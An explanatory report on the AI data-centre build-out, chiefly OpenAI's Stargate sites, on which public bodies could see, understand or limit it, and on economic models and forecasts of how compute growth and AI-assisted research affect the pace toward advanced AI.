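# Can Governments Oversee the Largest AI Data-Centre Programmes, and Does Faster Building Bring Advanced AI Sooner?

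## What is being built, and who could oversee it?

AI data centres are buildings full of specialised chips, where companies develop artificial intelligence systems and run them for users. The largest sites can each draw as much electricity as a big city. A few companies are building more data centres, mostly in the United States and mostly with private money. This construction, along with the chips and power supply it needs, is called the AI build-out.

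The build-out matters to governments for reasons beyond land, water and electricity bills. If more computing capacity brings more capable AI, the speed of construction affects when very capable systems arrive, and a public body that could slow construction could gain time to prepare for them. It is uncertain whether any public body could do this. It would have to know what the companies are building and how they use it, and it would need a legal means of slowing them.

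### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are within about 10 kilometres of each other, share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialised for AI. Microsoft and Meta mainly buy their chips from Nvidia, while Google and Amazon also design their own. The chips sit in servers alongside ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Cooling equipment, rows of diesel backup generators and an electrical substation stand outside the buildings.

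The usual measure of a site's size is the power it can draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). San Diego draws about 0.8 GW on average. Companies quote two versions of this number and do not always distinguish between them. IT power is what the computing hardware can draw, while total facility power adds cooling, lighting and losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives about 1.74 watts of IT power for each watt the chips draw, because the rest of the server and the network also use power. The whole site then needs about 1.2 times its IT power if it belongs to a hyperscaler (one of the few companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, that own the largest cloud data centres) and about 1.4 times otherwise. Each watt of chip power therefore requires about 2.1 to 2.4 watts for the whole site.

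In AI, "compute" means both computing capacity and the number of calculations a task uses. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Because chips differ, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents. One Nvidia H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which most training of leading models seems to use.

Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, land and utility works. It applies the same rate to every site, so its cost figures are not evidence of what any particular company paid.

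### Three uses of the same chips

Training makes a model. Thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Research experiments are the many smaller runs in which a developer tests new methods before committing to a large run. Serving, also called inference, means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it trained GPT-5.5 at a site in Abilene, Texas. The same post describes a loop in which more compute makes better models, which attract more use and revenue, which pay for more compute. OpenAI is arguing for its own spending here, but the loop does explain why a developer would not think of serving models to users as a separate business from research.

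Operators can switch chips between training models and serving them to users without putting up a new building. Training typically uses 8-bit numbers and serving more often uses 4-bit ones, but the same hardware can handle both. Operators can also divide a site among several jobs or customers, as Epoch AI points out in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A photograph of a one-gigawatt site therefore can't show whether it is training a new model or serving existing ones.

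### Stargate

Stargate is OpenAI's building programme, with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as its main partners. OpenAI announced it in January 2025, with a goal of 10 GW in the United States by 2029 and a headline cost of $500 billion. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported activity at all seven of the programme's US sites. Planned facility power across the sites totalled more than 9 GW, compared with New York City's peak demand of about 11 GW.

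Epoch AI has since updated its estimates site by site and now gives them in IT power. OpenAI is the user at all seven sites. The zeros in the table date from between April and July 2026, and the Lordstown figures are still from April.

| Site | IT power running | IT power planned | Planned compute (H100-equivalents) | Developer | Chip owner | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 824 MW | 1.0 million | Crusoe | Oracle | On-site gas and grid |
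| Shackelford County, Texas | 0 | 1,400 MW | 3.6 million | Vantage | Oracle | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 0 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | On-site fuel cells |
| Milam County, Texas | 0 | 857 MW | 2.5 million | SB Energy | SoftBank | Mostly new generation and storage from SB Energy |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 0 | 902 MW | 2.6 million | Vantage | Oracle | Grid |
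| Saline Township, Michigan | 0 | 988 MW | 2.9 million | Related Digital | Oracle | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | 0 | Under 300 MW (total facility power) | Under 0.3 million | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably grid |

Excluding Lordstown, the plans total 6.7 GW of IT power, about an eighth of which is running. The planned compute comes to almost 18 million H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million for all AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

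Everything now running is at Abilene. In April, Epoch AI overestimated the site's total facility power at 0.6 GW because it thought four of the eight buildings were working. Oracle stated on 22 April that 200 MW was operational, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) now dates the third and fourth buildings to late May, which halves the April figure. The site therefore had at most a quarter of its present compute when OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 there. Oracle confirmed in September that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI extrapolates the timing of the last two from how long the earlier ones took, so the full 824 MW is a good guess but unconfirmed.

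Epoch AI expects the five other large sites to reach full size in late 2028, and it has deliberately set several of these dates late. *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) adds a year to the date in a stormwater permit, and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan* (2026) allows an extra year after the utility's date for full power. The Wisconsin site is still listed at zero, but by late July roofs covered about half of two buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026). Lordstown, unlike the others, is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment. Satellite images from February showed some cleared land there but no large data centre under construction.

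Gigawatts are only a rough guide to compute, although Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) explains them as the industry's shorthand for how much electricity, and therefore how much AI compute, a site can provide. A gigawatt of IT power in New Mexico in 2028 should support about 2.4 times as much compute as a gigawatt in Abilene does now, because the chips will be newer. A legal limit set in gigawatts would therefore still allow compute to grow.

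The programme now extends beyond the seven sites. OpenAI said in April that it had already passed its goal to "secure" 10 GW of capacity, with more than 3 GW added in 90 days, but only about 0.3 GW was running across the seven sites at the time. In July, *OpenAI is spending $30 billion on a new mega 3.2 GW data* (Collins, 2026) reported a 3.2 GW project in Georgia. At Epoch AI's rates, $30 billion would roughly cover the buildings and utility works for a site that size, but not the chips. A month later, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported a lease larger than all seven sites together.

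Announced power figures on this scale should be discounted. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed sites above 100 MW, and that half of those built will reach their planned power. Uptime concludes that about 25% of the planned power will be used. This calculation leaves out the power used by sites that open but fall short of their plans, so 25% is too low on Uptime's own assumptions. The discount should also be smaller for the six large Stargate sites, where construction has started, than for the newer leases.

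A site's plans, and the company behind them, can change even during construction. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW project with the same developer, Crusoe.

### One site, several companies

According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), Vantage is building the Shackelford County campus, Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. A fourth company, VoltaGrid, will supply the electricity. In November 2026 Texas gave VoltaGrid a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 MW (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way...*). Its earlier permit, for 709 MW, covered less than half of what the campus needs. An official who wanted to know what the power is for would have to ask OpenAI, the company furthest removed from the permit.

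Ownership and use are split differently in Milam County. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, owns the land and both buildings and leases them to an OpenAI affiliate for 15 years, according to Baxtel's industry directory entry *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips. OpenAI is therefore the user of chips owned by its landlord's parent company.

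The company that owns a data centre may not be the one using it. SpaceX's AI business owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. Anthropic and SpaceX are both frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, and both compete with OpenAI. Contracts of this kind are often secret, and even when Epoch AI has good data on a site, it sometimes cannot tell who uses it or how much of it they use.

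### How fast the largest sites are growing

The record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and the record for IT power about every ten months since mid-2024, according to estimates from June and September 2026 in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At these rates, compute grows roughly 3.3 times a year and power 2.3 times. Compute has grown faster because chips have improved. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an increase of about 40% a year in compute per watt, matching the figure in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

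In September 2024, Colossus 1 had the most computing power of any AI data centre, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its successor, Colossus 2, passed 1.1 million in 2026. Colossus 2 also ranks first in electrical power, with 1,246 MW in Epoch AI's latest figures, and Abilene ranks third.

This pace may not last. If power capacity kept doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's present level, the largest site would reach about 4 GW by the second quarter of 2028. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the largest at that date would be Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at about 2.3 GW. Either growth in power will slow, or a site too new to be on Epoch AI's list will be built unusually fast.

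Epoch AI estimates that the AI compute companies add worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. The largest single sites have been growing faster than that, so a rising share of the world's compute may be concentrated at a few sites, which would give an overseer fewer places to watch.

### Seeing, understanding, limiting

Oversight here means that a public body can know what companies build and use, and can impose conditions on it, delay it or refuse it. This involves three tasks, and a government may succeed at one and fail at the others.

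Seeing means knowing which sites exist, how large they are and when they will run. Even this information is incomplete. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reports that he could not find out how many data centres the United States had built in 2025 compared with earlier years.

Understanding a site means knowing who uses its chips and for what. The public knows that Abilene produced GPT-5.5 because OpenAI chose to announce it. Limiting a site means having the power to delay or forbid it, or to attach conditions to it or its use.

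Many bodies share authority over these tasks, and none oversees them all. Local governments control land use and issue building permits, and their files are among the best public evidence of what is planned. They can also refuse projects, and Lordstown has banned future data centres. States typically decide on air pollution permits and regulate electricity utilities. For instance, the business news site Verdict reported that the Michigan project needed approval from the state's Public Service Commission.

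Grid operators and their regulators set the terms on which a large new customer may connect. They have less control where a developer brings its own power plant, as in Shackelford County and New Mexico, and the state's pollution permit matters more there. Texas paused approvals of such permits for two months before it cleared VoltaGrid's plant. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until new guardrails are in place.

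National legislatures have the widest reach because they can place duties on sites, chips or models anywhere in the country. National agencies can control chip exports. Financial supervisors can see some of the debt behind the build-out, since banks and listed companies must report to them, but they do not decide whether a data centre may open.

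## Why would more compute bring advanced AI sooner?

Delaying data centres would delay advanced AI only if the pace of AI research depends on computing capacity. Developers use chips to build better models in three ways: they carry out larger training runs, test more research ideas, and run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to do part of the research.

### From chips to better models

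More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which has improved performance across many kinds of tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

Experiments help less directly, by showing which changes to a model's design, data or training method work. The successful changes produce algorithmic progress, which means a developer needs less compute to get the same ability. The report's range for this gain is two- to sixfold a year.

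These experiments take up most of the compute used for research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu point out that companies also use compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs made up only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. Companies with few chips find it harder to experiment. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) lists this among the handicaps of the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI, which together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did.

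The use of agents as researchers is newer. Anthropic reports that AI completed 26% of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March (quoted in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Agents need chips to run on, just as chatbots do. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

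### An equation for the effect of compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models training and experiments with a pair of equations. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew exponentially.

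The training equation is

Y = F(A × C)

and the discovery equation, which follows a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Y is the time horizon in minutes, and t is time in years.
- C is training compute, in FLOP.
- A is the algorithmic multiplier. If A doubles, a training run achieves what previously took twice the compute. A × C is therefore called effective compute.
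- F is the function, of unknown form, that converts effective compute into a time horizon.
- E is the compute that goes on experiments.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly more experiments speed up discovery.
- β (beta) is how quickly discoveries get harder to make as A rises. Both λ and β are above zero.
- k is a constant.

Write g(X) for the proportional growth rate of any quantity X, and let γ (gamma) be the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The growth rates of two quantities add when the quantities multiply, so the training equation gives

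g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)]

Dividing the discovery equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

g(A) = k × E^λ / A^β

Suppose experimental compute grows at a steady rate. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, algorithmic progress speeds up, which makes A^β grow faster. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Progress settles at the rate where the two keep pace, so that λ × g(E) = β × g(A), or

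g(A) = (λ/β) × g(E)

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute, R = C + E. All three quantities then grow at the same rate, and the result is

g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g(R)

As long as γ stays constant, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute's growth rate halved, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues infer from the constant growth rates of compute and time horizons up to 2025 that γ was constant over that period. The claim that compute caused the growth in time horizons comes from the equations. The history alone could not establish it, since anything else that grew exponentially over those years would fit equally well.

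They estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β for OpenAI to be about 0.95. With these values, doubling training compute alone raises the time horizon by about 37%, while doubling all R&D compute raises it by about 85% once algorithms have caught up. Almost half of the effect of compute therefore comes through experiments, and a limit on only large training runs would miss that part.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

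Whitfill and colleagues used two families of public models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Within each family, the models share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The researchers mostly estimated time horizons from benchmark scores, and added a direct but less careful measurement for Llama. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

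A single slope fitted the 30 data points well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, that slope accounted for about 91% of the remaining variation (shared-slope R² = 0.906). But the lines levelled off for the largest models, which did worse than the slope predicted.

One explanation is that the largest models had too little data for their size. Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on the same body of text. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with an established formula that predicts a model's training error from its size and data. They calculated the least compute that could have reached each model's error. When they used that figure instead of the actual compute, the R² rose to 0.949. A curve that allowed γ to fall as compute rose fitted better still, at 0.972, so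 the levelling-off may be partly real. In that case, each further gain takes more compute than the straight line implies, and a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive. It covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but only two families of models, both from 2024. It also does not test the discovery equation, which is the more doubtful half of the argument. Comparing models that share the same algorithms can show what training compute does, but not whether experimental compute is what makes algorithms better.

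### What if compute stopped growing?

Read literally, the final equation implies that AI would stop improving as soon as compute stopped growing. But it describes only the steady state, in which algorithmic progress has had time to adjust to steady compute growth. The discovery equation itself gives a different answer. If E is frozen at time zero, when algorithms are improving at the rate g₀ from a level of A₀, then

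A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β × g₀ × t)^(1/β)

Over time, A grows roughly as t^(1/β). It rises without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling because the same experiments yield less as discoveries get harder.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year, though their 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. If the starting pace is 3.5-fold and β is 1, a value chosen purely for illustration, algorithms would improve about 2.25-fold in the first year of a freeze. They would take two years to achieve the 3.5-fold improvement that now takes one. The contribution from larger training runs would stop at once.

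A freeze might have less effect than this, because Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers out of their equations and assume that only experimental compute limits discovery. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. They say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

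In a version of the model where human researchers also contribute to discovery, time-horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50% if compute growth halved while hiring continued as before. Human staff make little difference to the result because their numbers grow slowly, at about 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI, while AI systems doing research can multiply much faster.

### The acceleration of 2026

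Progress has sped up since Whitfill and colleagues collected their data. In a November update from METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the earlier rate.

Growth in compute does not seem to account for the change. In the OpenAI data that Whitfill and colleagues used, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so by their equation R&D compute would now have to be growing about tenfold a year as well. The available figures are far lower. Compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of 3.3-fold for AI chips in total. Developers publish little about their research compute, so it could be growing faster than either figure,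 but it would have to be growing much faster to reach tenfold.

A change in how developers use compute may explain part of it. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever succeeded, used little compute until recently but has expanded quickly. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* described tenfold annual growth in early 2026 and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending. METR's November figures do not yet show that slowdown.

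AI help with research is the other main explanation, and the best evidence for it comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the team's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

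Both numbers are uncertain. The speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Unreleased models also matter to the estimate, as Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the case in full.

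The evidence for faster progress also comes mainly from tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. Narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones for some time. More compute would then bring AI systems that are better at AI research sooner, but would not speed up every other kind of advanced AI equally.

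### Do AI researchers make chips less important?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that compute matters no less than Whitfill and colleagues assumed, even if AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up. METR's finding about training compute leaves out the compute used for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, a company also has good reason to buy more capacity to test them.

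Tadepalli uses a formula in which the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work by both people and AI. The formula comes from Redwood Research's essay on Anthropic's Mythos model, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose AI makes labour K times as productive and the company expands its R&D compute K times to match. The pace then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K, with labour accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying labour's 55% share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

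This argument is about what Anthropic had reason to do, which may differ from what it did. The company would have had to buy extra research chips or take them from paying customers, and either could have kept the expansion small. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. With the labour weight of 0.67 that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, AI's share would be 54%. Tadepalli has still identified a gap in the inference from METR's findings, because a company can double its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster.

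How much labour can achieve without more chips depends on how easily it can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is high, more researchers can make up for fewer chips. When σ is zero, the scarcer input determines the rate of progress. Tadepalli's formula has a σ of 1. The table compares this with a σ of zero, assuming labour and compute start in balance.

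| Change in research labour | Change in R&D compute | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | None | 1.5 times | No change |
| 3.5 times | None | 2 times | No change |
| 10 times | None | 3.5 times | No change |
| None | 2 times | 1.4 times | No change |
| 2 times | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |

In a July note, METR (2026) gives similar numbers, guessing that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for overall R&D to double. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of international agreements to restrain AI, gives compute a comparable weight, with four times the research compute doubling the pace at a given level of AI ability. These figures are assumptions and informed guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence.

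If σ is near 1, AI systems that do research would make a halt to building less effective at delaying advanced AI, but would also make faster building more effective at bringing it sooner. A freeze on chips would slow research less than Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies, because better AI gets more research out of existing chips. Each additional chip would speed up research more than it used to, because many more ideas would be waiting for a test. In Tadepalli's formula, ten times as much labour makes an extra chip about 3.5 times as valuable for research.

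### Evidence on whether compute limits research

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from company data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline estimate, labour and compute were strong substitutes. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, σ was about zero. The data on research compute and wages were too limited to show which estimate is right.

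The disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. If methods that work in small runs also work in large ones, AI researchers could test huge numbers of ideas on existing chips. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that if each new generation of models needs proportionally larger experiments, software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, by which they mean years of progress within months. They regard the question as open. A freeze would complicate the question further, because training runs would stop growing and experiments would no longer need to keep up with them.

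Some improvements may help only at large scale. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured efficiency gain could come from a handful of methods that help more as training compute rises. Better data may account for most of the rest. If large-scale methods explain the gains, part of what researchers record as better software is a benefit of more chips, and that part would disappear if training runs stopped growing. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since relaxing some statistical assumptions changes certain estimates of algorithmic progress almost tenfold.

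The main evidence against a compute bottleneck comes from Anthropic's experience. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of pace through extra labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, though compute could still become a constraint later. That inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right that R&D compute also expanded, because the doubling would then not have come from labour alone. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but its forecast is for a company that can keep acquiring chips and is weak evidence about one that can't.

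Poor judgement, as well as limited compute, could hold AI researchers back. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to study takes judgement, which is harder to train than coding because success is difficult to define and slow to confirm. A developer with plenty of chips can partly make up for poor choices by testing more ideas, so weak judgement may increase the demand for compute.

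Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's help with research could already sustain an acceleration if compute and human labour stayed fixed. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which does more research, which produces better algorithms. Each round is stronger than the last only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research (λ/β in the earlier equations), the rise in research productivity from a more capable model, and the rise in capability from better algorithms.

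They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They find that a burst of progress could sustain itself only if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual effect, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, is 9%. At that level, the burst would fade without more compute or more people.

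The margin is small, however. Capability rises by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, so a threshold of 15% corresponds to a return to research of about 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If those measure the same quantity, the threshold falls to between 8% and 13%, a range that includes the estimate of 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the effect has been growing, and they published in September, before METR's report on Anthropic.

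Companies already have much of the data that would narrow this down. If a developer spends its money efficiently, the share that goes on each input approximates that input's contribution to research, so a breakdown of spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research would give the exponents directly. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the last of these. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation.

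### Compute in the AI 2027 and AI Futures forecasts

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its assumptions about chips come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which projected that the world's stock of AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The forecast has been close so far. It put the stock at 18 million by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million.

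Dean's allocation of compute within the leading company is more speculative, because it depends on the scenario's rapid progress. By the end of 2027 in the scenario, the company devotes about 6% of its compute to running a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, and 35% to experiments. If this is roughly right, running AI researchers will take much less compute than their experiments, and a shortage of chips would affect the testing of ideas long before it limited the number of researchers.

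*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later model from the same project, lets users change how fast compute grows. It extends METR's time-horizon trend, with slower progress if growth in compute or staff slows and faster progress as AI takes over research tasks. It also treats research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, separately from coding. In the model, once AI has automated coding, further improvement in coding helps less and less because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste helps more because the developer learns more from each experiment.

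In some simulations with this model, AI goes from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades, and superintelligence arrives only once there is more compute. Software accounts for most of the progress in a typical simulation, whereas training compute and algorithms contribute about equally in Whitfill and colleagues' equations. But software progress depends on compute for experiments, so slower data-centre construction would still reduce it.

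The dates in the AI Futures forecast now look less reliable than its structure. In December 2025 one of its authors gave a median date of mid-2032 for a leading developer to fully automate coding, with a one-in-ten chance of this happening by mid-2027. The project had pushed its forecasts back by three to five years, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. METR's report on Anthropic casts doubt on that revision. Mowshowitz places the doubling of pace several months earlier than the original *AI 2027* scenario did.

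Both forecasts distinguish a developer's compute from the world's supply. Dean forecasts that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4-fold a year, because the world total will grow 2.25-fold and the company's share of it 1.5-fold. Growth so far has roughly followed this pattern. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the world's stock of AI chips, most of which other companies still use. Slower construction would therefore not directly slow research, since a leading developer could outbid other users for existing capacity. The leaders will have less capacity to gain this way as their share grows. Epoch AI expects that share to become much larger within a few years, after which the leaders' compute could grow little faster than the world's supply.

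## How much time would slower building buy?

Whitfill and colleagues also used their equations to forecast dates. They converted OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute up to 2030 from dollars into FLOP, and compared this path with a continuation of the company's 2018–2025 trend. Both paths grow at a similar rate until about 2028, when OpenAI's projected growth slows. AI would reach a time horizon of one month in 2029 if the trend continued, but not until 2033 on OpenAI's projected path.

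The four-year delay in this scenario comes from a company's own spending plans, without any government limit on compute. A legal limit would lengthen the delay only if it pushed compute below those plans.

Slower building delays harder milestones more. AI will be able to complete month-long tasks half the time well before it can complete them 80% of the time, so more of the wait for the 80% milestone falls in the years of slower building. Whitfill and colleagues forecast that the 80% milestone will come seven years later than the trend implies. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, even a one-week horizon would come seven years late, compared with two years in the main forecast.

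Since 2025, time horizons have grown faster than the earlier trend of doubling every seven months. That trend was a reasonable estimate at the time, and METR (2026) got the same figure in January 2026 after re-estimating the later models with new tasks. At that rate, time horizons would have grown from about one hour in March 2025 to roughly seven hours by November 2026. The best public models instead reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues.

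If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the one-month horizon will arrive around September 2027, too early for OpenAI's projected slowdown to delay it. A horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, would follow in autumn 2028, so the slowdown would now mainly affect later milestones.

### From 27 hours to a working month

The same equations give a rough answer for a slowdown that starts now. A working month is about 167 hours, so the distance from 27 hours is

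log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

At 3.6 months each, these doublings take a little over nine months. If compute growth halved (from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, for example), the equations imply a doubling time of 7.2 months, and the same doublings would take about 19 months. The slowdown would add nine or ten months and return AI progress to roughly its 2019–2025 pace.

The table shows how much this answer depends on its assumptions.

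| Assumptions | Time at present pace | Time if compute growth halves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress halves at once | 9 months | 19 months | 9–10 months |
| Human research staff keep growing as before | 9 months | 17 months | 8 months |
| Algorithms keep improving at their present pace throughout | 9 months | 11 months | 2 months |
| The true starting point is 12 hours | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |
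| The true starting point is 62 hours | 5 months | 10 months | 5 months |

The third row matters most for policy. Whitfill and colleagues treat algorithmic progress as adjusting immediately to slower compute growth, because they estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months. That simplification matters little in a forecast to 2033, but here the whole period is about nine months. With their value for γ, going from 27 to 167 hours takes about 55 times as much effective compute, and at the present pace algorithmic progress would supply most of that increase. If that pace continued, the slowdown would affect only the training runs and delay reaching 167 hours by about two months. The real delay should be between two and ten months.

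The last two rows reflect doubts about the measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

All five rows assume that the equations still hold despite the acceleration of 2026. If AI researchers are causing that acceleration, halving compute growth would cut progress by less than half. If a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning is causing it, the milestone will come later anyway, and halving compute growth would delay it by more months.

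A 167-hour horizon on test tasks also does not mean that AI can do a month of ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, the same restriction would delay AI that can do a month of ordinary work by more than the table suggests, because a proportional slowdown adds more months to a longer wait.

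### Stopping growth early or late

Stopping compute growth completely would buy more time than halving it, but how much depends on when the stop begins. In the AI Futures model, with one set of inputs from early 2026, AI fully automates coding in 2030. Stopping the growth of training and experimental compute at the start of 2027 delays that date to 2039, while stopping it at the start of 2029 delays it only to March 2031.

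An early halt removes several years of growth that the developers would have needed. By 2029 they have most of the chips they need to automate coding, and experiments on those chips keep improving their algorithms for some time. The later halt still delays superintelligence, which then arrives four years after coding is automated instead of 1.3.

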